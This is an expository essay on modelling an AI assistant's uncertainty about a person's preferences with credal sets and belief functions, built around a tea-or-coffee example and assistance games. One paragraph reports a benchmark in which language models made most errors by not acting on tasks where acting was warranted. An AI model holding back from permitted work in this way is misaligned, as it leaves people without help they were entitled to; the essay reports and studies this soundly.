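# Representing an AI agent's ignorance about human preferences with imprecise probabilities

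## What does an AI agent not know about what people want?

In standard decision theory, an agent that does not know how things will turn out gives every possibility one exact probability. Imprecise probabilities are a family of alternatives for agents whose evidence does not support exact figures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) opens with the question of whether the Earth will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone might put the probability at 0.75 but have no reason to prefer that figure to 0.7497. The same difficulty arises when an agent is uncertain what another person wants. An AI agent, a program that acts on someone's behalf, often faces this difficulty because it usually has to act before that person has told it all their preferences.

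### Utility and expected utility

A utility function gives each outcome a number that measures how good it is for a person, based on that person's preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's preferences obey a short list of axioms, the person chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in a critical review, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, that the common methods of training AI on human feedback adopt this model.

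To find the expected utility of an action *a*, list the states the world might be in, multiply the utility of the action in each state by the probability of that state, and add up:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

The most important axiom here is completeness, which requires that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If she is indifferent, she values them equally, so any small improvement to one, such as adding a biscuit, makes her prefer it. A person who violates completeness finds some pairs of options incomparable, meaning that she neither prefers one nor values them equally. Adding a biscuit to one of these options may well leave her still undecided.

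### Serving a person whose utility function is hidden

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known formal statement of the problem of a helper that doesn't know what the person it is helping wants. A human and a robot play a game that starts with a random draw of a parameter θ, which fixes how much the human values each outcome. Only the human sees θ. Both then act, each watching the other, and both receive the human's reward. The robot therefore has a strong incentive to learn what the human wants, which it does by watching her. It can share her reward without acquiring her tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that "we don't want the robot to want coffee" when it sees from a person's morning behaviour that she wants some; it should learn to bring her coffee.

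Researchers now call such games assistance games. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, restate the three principles behind them: the robot's only aim is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. For years the games had only around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, scaled them up to a building task in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. In simulation, their assistant cut the building actions a model of a human player needed from 200 to 158, while the pair finished more of the house. It also saved real players effort. An assistance game rewards an assistant for asking a question whenever the answer is worth having,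 but Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual training on human ratings discourages clarifying questions because it rewards single answers that look good on their own.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example of how a robot should act when it is uncertain about what a human wants. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ, but the robot knows only that θ is between 0 and 1 and has a belief about its likely values. Once the robot can learn nothing more, it should maximise expected reward, which depends only on the mean of that belief because the reward is linear in θ. If the mean is *m*, the three options have expected rewards of 90*m*, 90(1 − *m*) and 50. The robot therefore makes only paperclips when *m* is above 5/9, only staples when *m* is below 4/9, and 50 of each when *m* is in between.

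Suppose one robot is certain that θ is exactly one half, which means that the human values a paperclip and a staple equally. A second robot has no idea what θ is and spreads its belief evenly from 0 to 1. Both beliefs have a mean of one half, so both robots make 50 of each and expect the same reward. Even though the setting is built around the robot's uncertainty, a robot that doesn't know a person's favourite behaves just like one that knows she has none when it has to act.

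### A drink for someone

A smaller example illustrates this. An assistant has to choose a drink for a person who is either a tea-lover (state T) or a coffee-lover (state C). The right drink is worth 1 to her, the wrong one 0, and water 0.4 in both states. For a tea-lover, the 0.4 means that water is as good as a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of tea and a 60 per cent chance of coffee. The assistant gives T probability *p*.

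An indifferent person gets 0.5 from either tea or coffee and, like the others, 0.4 from water. She is a separate case, in which the assistant knows exactly whom it is serving, rather than a third state it has to consider.

| Drink | Tea-lover (T) | Coffee-lover (C) | Expected utility | With *p* = 0.5 | Indifferent person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 1 | 0 | *p* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coffee | 0 | 1 | 1 − *p* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
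| Water | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With *p* = 0.5, each option has the same expected utility as it does for the indifferent person. An assistant that considers only expected utility will therefore treat the two people alike, pouring either tea or coffee with no reason to favour one.

The 0.5 for the indifferent person is a convenience. Any value above 0.4 would leave her tied between tea and coffee and less pleased with water, but 0.5 makes the sums agree exactly. The 0.4 for water matters more. Water is the safe drink, better than the wrong one and worse than the right one, but an assistant with a single probability *p* will never serve it, however little it knows about the person, because either *p* or 1 − *p* is always at least 0.5. The office robot's compromise, by contrast, was the best choice for beliefs near the middle.

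### Four cases behind one tie

At least four different situations can leave an assistant with no reason to favour tea over coffee.

The person may be indifferent between two options. In that case she has made up her mind, and the assistant isn't missing any information about what she wants. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that an indifferent person's failure to prefer either option is "born of a determination that they are equally preferable", whereas someone who is undecided hasn't determined this.

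The evidence may be evenly balanced. Suppose the assistant has a log of a hundred earlier guests, fifty of whom preferred tea and fifty coffee, and nothing distinguishes today's guest from them. The assistant does not know which drink she prefers, but it has good grounds for *p* = 0.5.

The assistant may also have no evidence at all, as on its first day at work, with its first guest and no log. It can still reach *p* = 0.5 by arguing that nothing favours either answer, so both should get equal probability. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference. The name can mislead here, because the principle concerns the assistant's evidence and not the guest's tastes. The argument is also fragile, because its result depends on how the assistant divides up the possibilities. If it counts lovers of espresso and lovers of filter coffee separately, the probability of T falls to one third, even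 though the assistant has learned nothing new about the guest.

Here, ignorance means that the agent lacks the evidence to say which option the person prefers, or how likely each answer is. The assistant with the log knows the odds but not the preference, and the assistant on its first day knows neither. To describe this difference, the philosopher James Joyce distinguishes the balance of evidence (which way it leans) from its weight (how much of it there is). A probability of 0.5 reflects only the balance, so it is the same whether it is based on a hundred guests or none.

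Defenders of exact probabilities can fairly reply that the weight of evidence affects how the assistant learns. Suppose both assistants began by treating every possible share of tea-lovers among guests as equally likely, and today's guest turns out to love tea. The assistant without a log raises its probability that the next guest loves tea from 0.5 to about 0.67, while the assistant with the log raises it only to about 0.505. So a single probability distribution over a rich enough set of possibilities does reflect how much the agent knows. But this makes no difference to the choice of today's drink, because both assistants have the same expected utilities now, and nothing in the standard theory would allow the less informed one to be more careful.

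In the last case, the person's own preferences are incomplete. For example, she might judge drinks by how awake they keep her in the afternoon and how well she sleeps afterwards. Coffee keeps her more awake, but she sleeps better after tea. If she has no settled rate at which she trades one benefit for the other, tea and coffee are incomparable for her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a more serious example: choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. They also cite experiments which indicate that people do have incomplete preferences.

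Incomplete preferences can produce the same numbers as ignorance about preferences, so the two are easy to confuse. If drinks are scored on sleep and on wakefulness, with tea getting 1 and 0, coffee 0 and 1, and water 0.4 and 0.4, the result is the same table as for T and C. Its columns can represent either two guesses about a person who knows what she wants or two considerations that pull one person in different directions. Only the first kind of doubt goes away when the assistant learns more about her.

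People who collect preference data for AI training face the same confusion. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let a human judge comparing two courses of behaviour give one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. They add that a judge may answer "incomparable" because the information is incomplete or the request ambiguous, or because the options really conflict, as speed conflicts with safety in driving. People commonly discard these answers without asking which reason applied. Benavoli and colleagues warn of another case that looks similar, in which a person has a single scale of value but cannot tell which of two nearly equal options ranks higher on it.

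### Act, ask or leave alone

The assistant should act differently in each of these cases. If the person is indifferent, it should pour either drink without asking. If she is equally likely to be a tea-lover or a coffee-lover, a truthful answer raises the expected utility from 0.5 to 1, so asking is worthwhile whenever the question itself lowers her utility by less than 0.5. If the assistant can't reach her, the log of a hundred guests justifies serving tea or coffee rather than water. An assistant with no evidence has just as much reason to ask, but when it can't, its case for tea over water depends on a probability of 0.5 that it got from a symmetry argument, and serving water looks more defensible. If her own preferences are incomplete, the question "tea or coffee?" has no answer. She may pick one if pressed, and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a fully rational person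 forced to choose in this way can look error-prone to the robot that learns from her. It would be better to set out both drinks and let her decide, or leave the matter open.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns part of this into a test for language models. Its rule needs no probabilities. The assistant lists the acceptable actions for each preference the person might have. If some action is on every list, the assistant takes it. If every list has an action but no action is on all of them, it asks the question that would settle which action to take. If the person's requirements rule out every action, it proposes the smallest permitted change to them. The assistant therefore acts for the indifferent person, since tea and coffee are both acceptable, but asks the person whose preference is unknown, since T allows only tea and C allows only coffee.

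The models made most of their errors on tasks where they could have acted. Over 4,320 tasks such as choosing a flat for a group or scheduling a meeting, half of which called for action, GPT-6 Astra made 321 faulty decisions, 303 of them on the tasks that called for action. It went wrong on about 14 per cent of those tasks and on fewer than 1 per cent of the others. Claude-5-Sonnet made 551 faulty decisions, 468 of them on tasks that called for action. Some of these errors were due to the instructions. When Li and colleagues specified the form of the answer in a second set of tasks, the share of matched pairs in which GPT-6 Astra got both decisions right rose from 77 to 98 per cent. The test also gives the model the list of possible preferences, so it measures how a model handles ignorance already described to it, whereas a working assistant has to recognise its ignorance unaided.

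The agent must also know whom or what to consult. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) proposes that the agent should ask the user when plausible readings of her goal lead to different actions, and check the world when it is unsure about outside facts, such as whether there is any tea in the cupboard. This assumes that the user has the missing information about her goal, which is false when her preferences are incomplete.

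An agent with a single probability distribution can handle much of this. It asks the person whose preference it doesn't know and doesn't bother the indifferent one, because only the first person's answer would change what it pours. Incomplete preferences don't by themselves require imprecise probabilities either. Benavoli and colleagues insist that the two are separate issues, because a robot can hold one exact distribution over people who each have several utility functions, and learn from their choices in the ordinary way. The problem is worst when the agent cannot ask and has no evidence. Assistance games exclude that situation by assumption. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) follows the earlier literature in assuming that the human and the robot both know the starting distribution over goals. An assistant on its first day has no such distribution, and if it sets *p* = 0.5, it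 treats the odds as known when they are not.

That leaves two questions. The first is whether an agent can represent the four cases differently, for example with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, or with a belief function, which measures how far the evidence supports each claim. The second is whether the agent can use the difference to make better choices. If an assistant has recorded that it doesn't know the person's tastes, does it then have a rule for choosing among tea, coffee and water that serves her better than acting as if it knew the odds?

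## What does a credal set add to a single probability distribution?

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that together represent a belief. An assistant on its first day can keep every value of *p* that its evidence leaves open, in this case every value from 0 to 1, instead of settling on *p* = 0.5. Researchers call the set of all distributions the vacuous credal set and use it to represent complete ignorance. The assistant with the log of a hundred guests can hold a set containing only *p* = 0.5. An assistant that has heard only that between 30 and 60 per cent of guests love tea would hold the values from 0.3 to 0.6.

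The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a credal set to a committee. Each distribution is one member's opinion, and the committee as a whole represents the agent's beliefs. When evidence arrives, every member updates in the ordinary way, and any member who gave that evidence zero probability drops out.

### Lower and upper expectation

Each distribution gives a drink its own expected utility. The lower expectation of an action *a* is the smallest of these values across the credal set *K*, and the upper expectation is the largest:

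$$\underline{E}(a)=\min_{p\in K}\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)\qquad\qquad \overline{E}(a)=\max_{p\in K}\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

If *p* lies between 0.3 and 0.6, the expected utility of tea is between 0.3 and 0.6, and that of coffee is between 0.4 and 0.7. The expected utility of water is exactly 0.4, because both kinds of guest value it equally. With the vacuous set, the expected utilities of tea and coffee both range from 0 to 1, while that of water is still 0.4.

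Credal sets are usually convex, which means that a set containing two distributions also contains every mixture of them. Adding the mixtures doesn't change the lower or upper expectation of any action. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so a mixture's expected utility is never below the lower or above the higher of the two distributions' expected utilities.

But the two numbers leave out part of the belief. Suppose the assistant can serve tea with a biscuit that adds 0.1 to the guest's utility whatever her taste. With the vacuous set, the expected utility of plain tea ranges from 0 to 1, and that of tea with a biscuit from 0.1 to 1.1. The ranges overlap almost completely, yet the biscuit adds exactly 0.1 at every value of *p*. To compare two actions, the assistant has to calculate the difference between them under each distribution first, then find the range of those differences.

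### Three people and a biscuit

The table applies this to an indifferent guest, a guest about whom the evidence is balanced, and a guest about whom the assistant knows nothing. Square brackets show a range.

| | Indifferent | Balanced (*p* = 0.5) | Unknown (*p* anywhere in [0, 1]) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of tea | 0.5 | 0.5 | [0, 1] |
| Expected utility of coffee | 0.5 | 0.5 | [0, 1] |
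| Advantage of tea over coffee | 0 | 0 | [−1, 1] |
| Value of asking first | 0 | 0.5 | [0, 0.5] |
| Advantage of tea with a biscuit over coffee | 0.1 | 0.1 | [−0.9, 1.1] |
| Does the biscuit settle the choice? | Yes | Yes | No |

If *p* is the probability that a guest is a tea-lover rather than a coffee-lover, the expected advantage of tea over coffee is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. If she answers truthfully, asking guarantees her the right drink, worth 1. Without asking, the assistant can expect at most the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. The value of asking is therefore the smaller of the two. It is 0.5 when *p* = 0.5 and falls to 0 when *p* is 0 or 1, because an assistant that is certain expects to learn nothing.

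The biscuit serves as a sweetening test. A small improvement settles the choice between tied options but can leave the choice between incomparable ones open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this test against the behaviourist claim that one could never tell indifference from having no view based on a person's choices. With the vacuous set, the assistant neither ranks one drink above the other nor treats them as tied. The guest may still have a definite ranking, with coffee far above tea.

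The biscuit breaks the tie both for the indifferent guest and for the guest about whom the evidence is balanced, so only the value of asking distinguishes those two cases. An assistant therefore has to look at both rows to distinguish all three cases.

The biscuit's value also matters. If the evidence narrows *p* to between 0.48 and 0.52, the advantage of tea lies between −0.04 and 0.04, and a biscuit worth 0.1 settles the choice just as it does for an exact tie. With the vacuous set, the biscuit would have to be worth more than 1 to settle the choice, which is more than the full difference in value between the right drink and the wrong one.

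### How far one distribution can go

A Bayesian who uses a single distribution can point out that the first two columns of the table contain no ranges, so the assistant only needs a distribution over utility functions to tell these two cases apart. For the indifferent guest, it puts all the probability on one function, which gives tea and coffee a utility of 0.5 each. For the guest in the balanced case, it puts half on the tea-lover's function and half on the coffee-lover's. The average utilities are the same, but the spreads differ. The gap between tea and coffee is certainly 0 for the indifferent guest and either +1 or −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1.

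This spread determines the value of asking. The better of two options with utilities *A* and *B* is worth (*A* + *B* + |*A* − *B*|)/2. If the options have equal expected utility, finding out which is better is therefore worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,E\,|A-B|$$

or half the expected size of the gap between them. That gives 0 for the indifferent guest and 0.5 for the other, as in the table.

Benavoli and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind. Their robot can carry out a new action, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then allows the action or blocks it. If the robot is uncertain about the human's utility function and she always picks the better option, deferring is always optimal, because the average of the higher of two values is never less than the higher of their averages. The robot's belief is a Gaussian process, a standard way to define a single probability distribution over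 functions. When the two options have the same average utility, deferring raises expected utility by about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the difference between them. If sending a message lowers utility, the robot should defer only when this gain is at least as large as that loss.

They also simulated 1,000 games in which the robot first learned from 30 noisy choices. The robot never deferred when it kept only its single best estimate of the utility function, but it did when it kept a spread around that estimate. Different ways of approximating the spread led to similar decisions. So a robot needs to represent uncertainty about the human's utility function, but one ordinary distribution is enough for that.

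A single distribution can also represent uncertainty about people with incomplete preferences. Benavoli and colleagues gave a simulated person two utility functions and let her leave a choice open when the two disagreed. A robot with an ordinary prior used 100 of her choices to recover both functions closely enough to reproduce her choices.

This example is part of their reply to the philosopher Sven Neth, who had criticised assistance games, arguing that an AI agent may lack the information to assign exact probabilities and should then use sets of probabilities. Benavoli and colleagues answer that whether the agent's probabilities are exact is a separate issue from whether the person's preferences are. A robot could hold one exact distribution over the credal sets that a person might have. They see no harm in the agent learning with exact probabilities, but they consider it unrealistic to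 assume that a single utility function describes each person.

The reply doesn't address Neth's worry about missing information, because its game, like other assistance games, assumes a shared prior. This may not matter much for a robot with a lot of data, since the data will usually outweigh the prior, but an assistant on its first day has only the prior to go on.

### Is the case of no evidence the only one left?

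So far, a credal set seems to be needed only to distinguish balanced evidence from no evidence. In that case, a single distribution lets the less informed agent learn faster but gives it no reason to act more carefully. A theory that gave extra weight to stable probabilities could give it one, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a theory would depart from the standard one as much as credal sets do.

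Daniel Ellsberg's urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". If the colours have probabilities *r*, *b* and *y*, the first preference requires *r* > *b*. The second requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and so *b* > *r*, which means no single distribution allows both. A credal set with *r* = 1/3 and *b* anywhere from 0 to 2/3 gives bets on red and "not red" exact expected values of 1/3 and 2/3, while the value of a bet on blue ranges from 0 to 2/3 and that of a bet on "not blue" from 1/3 to 1. An agent that dislikes such ranges can then choose as these people do.

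Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain the pattern differently. People who offer bets often know something the other side doesn't, so a habit of avoiding unknown odds makes sense, and a model with exact probabilities can reproduce that habit. If they are right, the habit is a poor guide for the assistant, because nobody chose the guest's taste to trick the assistant. Ellsberg's urn shows that a single distribution can't express this kind of caution, but not whether the assistant ought to be cautious.

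Some cases fall between balanced evidence and no evidence. Suppose the log shows that 60 per cent of guests love tea and 70 per cent take milk, but not which guests do both. The assistant can make milky tea, worth 1 to a guest who wants both and 0 to anyone else, or serve water, worth 0.4. At least 30 per cent of guests must want both, because 60 and 70 add up to 130, and at most 60 per cent can. If the assistant assumes that the two tastes are independent, it puts the probability that a guest wants both at 0.42, so it makes milky tea. If it assumes that milk goes mainly with coffee, it puts the probability nearer 0.3, so it serves water. The log supports neither assumption, so a credal set keeps the whole range from 0.3 to 0.6.

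A single distribution can also misrepresent disagreement between advisers. Suppose one colleague tells the assistant that a third of guests want tea and a third want milk, and another puts both figures at two thirds. Both say the tastes are independent. Averaging their opinions gives a probability of 5/18 that a guest wants both tea and milk, but if the tastes were independent, the averaged figures of one half each would give 1/4. Averaging has introduced a link between tea and milk that both colleagues deny. A set containing only the two opinions preserves the independence they agree on, but a convex set containing both doesn't, because it also contains the average.

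Credal sets are therefore useful whenever evidence limits the probabilities without fixing them, and having no evidence is the extreme case. However, the width of the probability interval doesn't reliably show how much evidence an agent has, although Peter Walley, who wrote the standard book on the subject, tentatively suggested using it as a measure. If one reliable source reports that nine guests in ten love tea and another reports one in ten, the assistant may hold the interval from 0.1 to 0.9, but it could hold the same interval after hearing almost nothing. Belief functions, which attach weights to sets of possibilities, give an agent another way to record that its evidence has no bearing on which possibility is true.

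### Why not use the best guess?

An agent with a credal set could still average over it and act on the result. The average of all values from 0 to 1 is 0.5, which brings the agent back to a single distribution. One argument for averaging is that the agent may find some members of the set more plausible than others, and the set alone doesn't represent those differences.

If the assistant has evidence for such weights, it should use it. If it has none, equal weights are the obvious choice, but the result then depends on how the assistant describes the problem, as it does under the principle of indifference. Suppose that only guests from one town love tea, and the assistant knows neither what share of guests come from that town nor what share of those love tea. The share of all guests who love tea is the product of these two shares, so it could be anything from 0 to 1, with a midpoint of 0.5.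 If the assistant instead takes the midpoint of each share and multiplies them, it gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and now pours coffee.

Changing the units can have the same effect. Suppose a guest would give between one and four biscuits for a cup of tea, and the assistant spreads its belief evenly over that range. The probability that she would give more than two is then 2/3. If the assistant instead spreads its belief evenly over cups per biscuit, from a quarter of a cup to a whole one, that probability is 1/3. The vacuous set avoids this problem because it contains every distribution on either scale. Jon Williamson, who defends choosing the most even distribution available, accepts that the result depends on the language used to describe the problem, but argues that the choice of language encodes some evidence. That may be true of a language that people have refined through long use, but it is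 harder to believe of the choice between biscuits per cup and cups per biscuit.

Critics of credal sets object that the assistant has to pour something. If it pours tea, it has in effect treated tea as at least as good as coffee, so it might as well state the probability behind that choice. But it may have poured tea because the kettle was already on. If asked for a single probability, it might say 0.5, and that could be its best single answer without accurately describing what it believes.

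A stronger objection is that both ends of an interval are arbitrary too. An agent that can't justify choosing a probability of 0.45 over 0.46 can hardly justify choosing an interval from 0.3 to 0.6 over one from 0.28 to 0.63. Defenders reply that an interval reduces the arbitrariness without removing it. This is reasonable when moving the ends a little leaves the decision unchanged, but if the decision depends on exactly where an end lies, the agent is no better off than with a single number.

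Some critics suggest the simpler approach of keeping one probability and noting how far it would move after, say, an hour of research. This is enough to decide whether the research is worth doing. They also point out that skilled forecasters give exact probabilities for murky political questions and do better than chance, so exact figures can be informative even when nobody can fully justify them. This is a good reason to use exact figures on questions like those the forecasters have practised on. A real assistant would usually be in that position with tea and coffee, since it would know roughly how popular each drink is. The case for a credal set is stronger for wishes that few people have ever had reason to state.

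### One of these, or all of these?

A set of utility functions can be either epistemic or ontic, a distinction Couso and Dubois (2014) draw in *Statistical reasoning with set-valued information*. An epistemic set lists the possible values of something that has only one. If someone knows only roughly when a president was born, the possible dates form an interval, which better information will shrink. An ontic set is itself the thing described, such as the set of languages a person speaks. If she speaks English and French, learning more about her won't reduce the set to one language.

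The numbers an agent derives depend on which kind of set it has. Suppose the log covers ten guests and lists only "tea" for four, only "coffee" for two and "tea, coffee" for the other four. If each entry lists every drink the guest likes, exactly eight guests like tea. If each entry instead lists the drinks that might be the guest's single favourite, tea is the favourite of between four and eight guests.

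Updating also differs between the two readings, as Couso and Dubois warn. If today's guest is one of the ten and says that she doesn't like coffee, then on the first reading all six entries that mention coffee drop out and four remain. On the second reading, the entries list possible favourites, so if she says that coffee isn't her favourite, only the two "coffee" entries drop out. Eight remain, and the four "tea, coffee" entries now leave tea as the only possible favourite.

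Suppose a set contains two utility functions, one that ranks tea above coffee and one that ranks coffee above tea. The set is epistemic if a guest has one of these functions and the assistant doesn't know which, and ontic if she judges drinks by both at once. An assistant that treats an ontic set as epistemic will keep asking the guest a question she can't answer. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will leave the choice open when the guest would gladly have said "tea".

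Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, recognise two kinds of gap in what is known about someone's preferences. A company that studies its customers through surveys and past purchases will rarely have enough data to work out all their preferences. A person may also be unable to compare outcomes she has little experience of, in which case the gap is in her own preferences. They represent both kinds of gap with the set of all utility functions that fit the known comparisons. This is convenient for computing which actions are acceptable, but an assistant that can ask questions also needs to know which kind of gap it faces.

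Economists make a related distinction between two kinds of indecisiveness in a single person. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, separate indecisiveness in beliefs, where a person has many probability distributions and one utility function, from indecisiveness in tastes, where she has one distribution and many utility functions. Someone with one utility function can rank any two outcomes she would get for certain, however unsure she is about the world. Someone with one distribution can rank bets that pay the same prize on different events, provided all her utility functions agree that the prize is worth having. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, propose separate measures for the two kinds, so a person can score high on one and low on the other.

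The distinction between indecisiveness in beliefs and indecisiveness in tastes applies differently to an assistant, because the guest's tastes are part of the world it is uncertain about. If she has one definite taste and the assistant doesn't know which, the indecisiveness is in the assistant's beliefs, but if she is torn between two considerations, it is in her tastes.

The assistant may also not know which of these guests it is serving. It then needs an epistemic set whose members can themselves be ontic sets. The possibilities would include a guest with the tea-lover's function, one with the coffee-lover's, and one with both. The assistant can put a single distribution over these possibilities, as Benavoli and colleagues in effect do, or use a credal set if it has no grounds for choosing one. Both approaches keep the assistant's ignorance separate from the guest's incomparability.

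### Putting utilities on one scale

The table of three guests also assumes that the guests' utilities are on a common scale. A person's choices determine her utility function except for its zero point and unit. The tea-lover's utilities of 1 for tea, 0 for coffee and 0.4 for water could just as well be 10, 0 and 4, and she would make all the same choices. But an assistant that gives the tea-lover and the coffee-lover a probability of one half each would now value tea at 5, water at 2.2 and coffee at 0.5. Tea and coffee would no longer tie unless *p* were 1/11.

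The usual remedy is to give everyone's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. The drinks example does this for tea-lovers and coffee-lovers, and Jansen and colleagues do it for the utility functions in their sets. This makes averaging possible, but it assumes that the difference between the best drink and the worst matters equally to everyone. If tea-lovers can't bear coffee but coffee-lovers will happily drink tea, the assistant should favour tea even when the two groups are equally common. The biscuit depends on the same assumption, since it has to be worth 0.1 on both scales.

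Learning from choices doesn't automatically solve this. Benavoli and colleagues note that their robot can learn a utility function only up to changes that preserve the order of the options. If the person's choices contain no errors, they show which options she prefers but not by how much, so the distances between options in the robot's average utilities must come from its prior.

A credal set removes the need for a single *p*, but not the need for a common utility scale. Comparing expected utilities requires a common unit, and comparing lower expectations also requires a common zero. Suppose someone adds 5 to all three of the tea-lover's utilities. With a single *p*, the ranking stays the same because every drink's expected utility rises by the same amount. With the vacuous set, water originally had the highest lower expectation, 0.4 against 0 for both tea and coffee. After the change, the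 lower expectations are 0 for tea, 1 for coffee and 0.4 for water, so coffee ranks highest.

If one action is better than another under every utility function in the set, it stays better however those functions are stretched or shifted. For example, every function ranks tea with a biscuit above plain tea, but the functions don't all agree on whether tea is better than coffee, which is the choice the assistant has to make.

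If the guest has one definite utility function, the assistant might find a common unit by asking how many biscuits she would give up to avoid the wrong drink. The answer helps only if a biscuit is worth about the same to tea-lovers as to coffee-lovers, but this is more plausible than assuming they all care equally about their drinks. The guest torn between sleeping well and staying awake has no settled answer to the question, because she has no rate of exchange between the two.

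## How do belief functions record that nothing is known?

A belief function spreads a total weight of 1, called mass, over sets of possible answers, each containing one answer or several. Suppose there are three possible answers about a guest: tea is better for her, coffee is better, or the two are equal. If an agent has evidence that coffee isn't better, but none that favours either of the other two answers, it can put mass on that pair as a whole. With an ordinary probability distribution, it would have to divide the weight between them. Mass on the set of all three answers favours none of them, so the agent puts there any mass that it has no evidence for placing on a smaller set.

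Any claim *A*, such as "tea is better", then gets two numbers:

$$Bel(A)=\sum_{B\subseteq A} m(B)\qquad\qquad Pl(A)=\sum_{B\cap A\neq\emptyset} m(B)$$

The belief in a claim is the total mass on sets that lie inside it, which is the evidence that implies the claim. Its plausibility is the total mass on sets that overlap it, which is the evidence that doesn't contradict the claim. The table gives both for the three guests from the previous section.

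| | Indifferent | Balanced | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 1 on {equal} | 0.5 on {tea better}, 0.5 on {coffee better} | 1 on all three answers together |
| Belief and plausibility of "equal" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Belief and plausibility of "tea better" | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |

The assistant has zero belief in "equal" for both the balanced guest and the unknown one. The plausibility of "equal" is 0 for the balanced guest, because the assistant has ruled it out, and 1 for the unknown guest, because it has no evidence either way. The unknown column represents more ignorance than the vacuous credal set in the earlier drinks table, which covered only tea-lovers and coffee-lovers. An assistant that knows the guest has a favourite, but not which, puts mass 1 on {tea better, coffee better}.

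Glenn Shafer, who built the theory in 1976 from Arthur Dempster's work in statistics, explained where the masses come from by comparing evidence to a coded message. As Denœux and Shenoy (2019) describe it in *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions*, a sender picks a code at random with known probabilities, and under each code the message means that the truth lies in a certain set. The mass of a set is the probability that the message means exactly that. For a simple case, suppose a receptionist who may be unreliable says that the guest likes tea and coffee equally, and the assistant trusts her with probability 0.6. That answer gets a mass of 0.6. If she isn't trustworthy, her words are not evidence for any answer, so the other 0.4 goes to the set of all three answers. An assistant with a single distribution would need a prior to divide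 that 0.4 among them.

### A fourth answer

A guest with incomplete preferences fits none of the three answers, but adding a fourth, "incomparable", covers her case. The assistant then puts mass 1 on {incomparable} if it knows she is torn, and mass 1 on the set of all four answers if it knows nothing. The distinction between a torn guest and an indifferent one comes mostly from the longer list, since an ordinary probability distribution over the same four answers would also separate them.

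Sets are useful when the evidence narrows the possible answers but leaves more than one. If the guest shrugs and says she has no preference, the assistant might put 0.9 on {equal, incomparable} and 0.1 on the set of all four possibilities. It then has a belief of 0.9 that neither drink is better for her, but a belief of 0 that they are equal, because her response is equally consistent with the drinks being incomparable.

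Zhang, Bouadi and Martin (2018), in *A Clustering Model for Uncertain Preferences Based on Belief Functions*, use these four answers for every pair of options. Masson, Destercke and Denoeux (2014), in *Modelling and predicting partial orders from pairwise belief functions*, use three: one option is better, the other is better, or they are incomparable. They put the remaining mass on the whole set. They call two options incomparable whenever neither ranks above the other, which includes ties, so an indifferent guest and a torn one would get the same entry.

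### Combining two reports

Suppose the cook now says the guest prefers tea, and the assistant trusts the cook with probability 0.5. Dempster's rule combines the two reports by multiplying their masses and assigning each product to the set of answers that both original sets contain.

| | Cook: 0.5 on {tea better} | Cook: 0.5 on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist: 0.6 on {equal} | 0.3 on nothing (contradiction) | 0.3 on {equal} |
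| Receptionist: 0.4 on all three | 0.2 on {tea better} | 0.2 on all three |

The rule discards the contradictory 0.3, called the conflict, and divides the remaining masses by 0.7 so that they again add up to 1. This leaves about 0.43 on {equal}, 0.29 on {tea better} and 0.29 on all three. "Equal" now has a belief of 0.43 and a plausibility of 0.71, while "coffee better" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.29.

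The division is justified because the receptionist and the cook contradict each other, so they can't both be trustworthy. When the assistant rules that case out, the receptionist's probability of being trustworthy falls from 0.6 to 0.43 and the cook's from 0.5 to 0.29.

The rule also requires independent evidence. If the cook had merely repeated the receptionist's remark, and the assistant counted it as a separate report with mass 0.6 on {equal}, its belief in "equal" would rise from 0.6 to 0.84 without any new evidence. Combining a report with total ignorance, however, leaves the report unchanged.

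### Should the agent discard the conflict?

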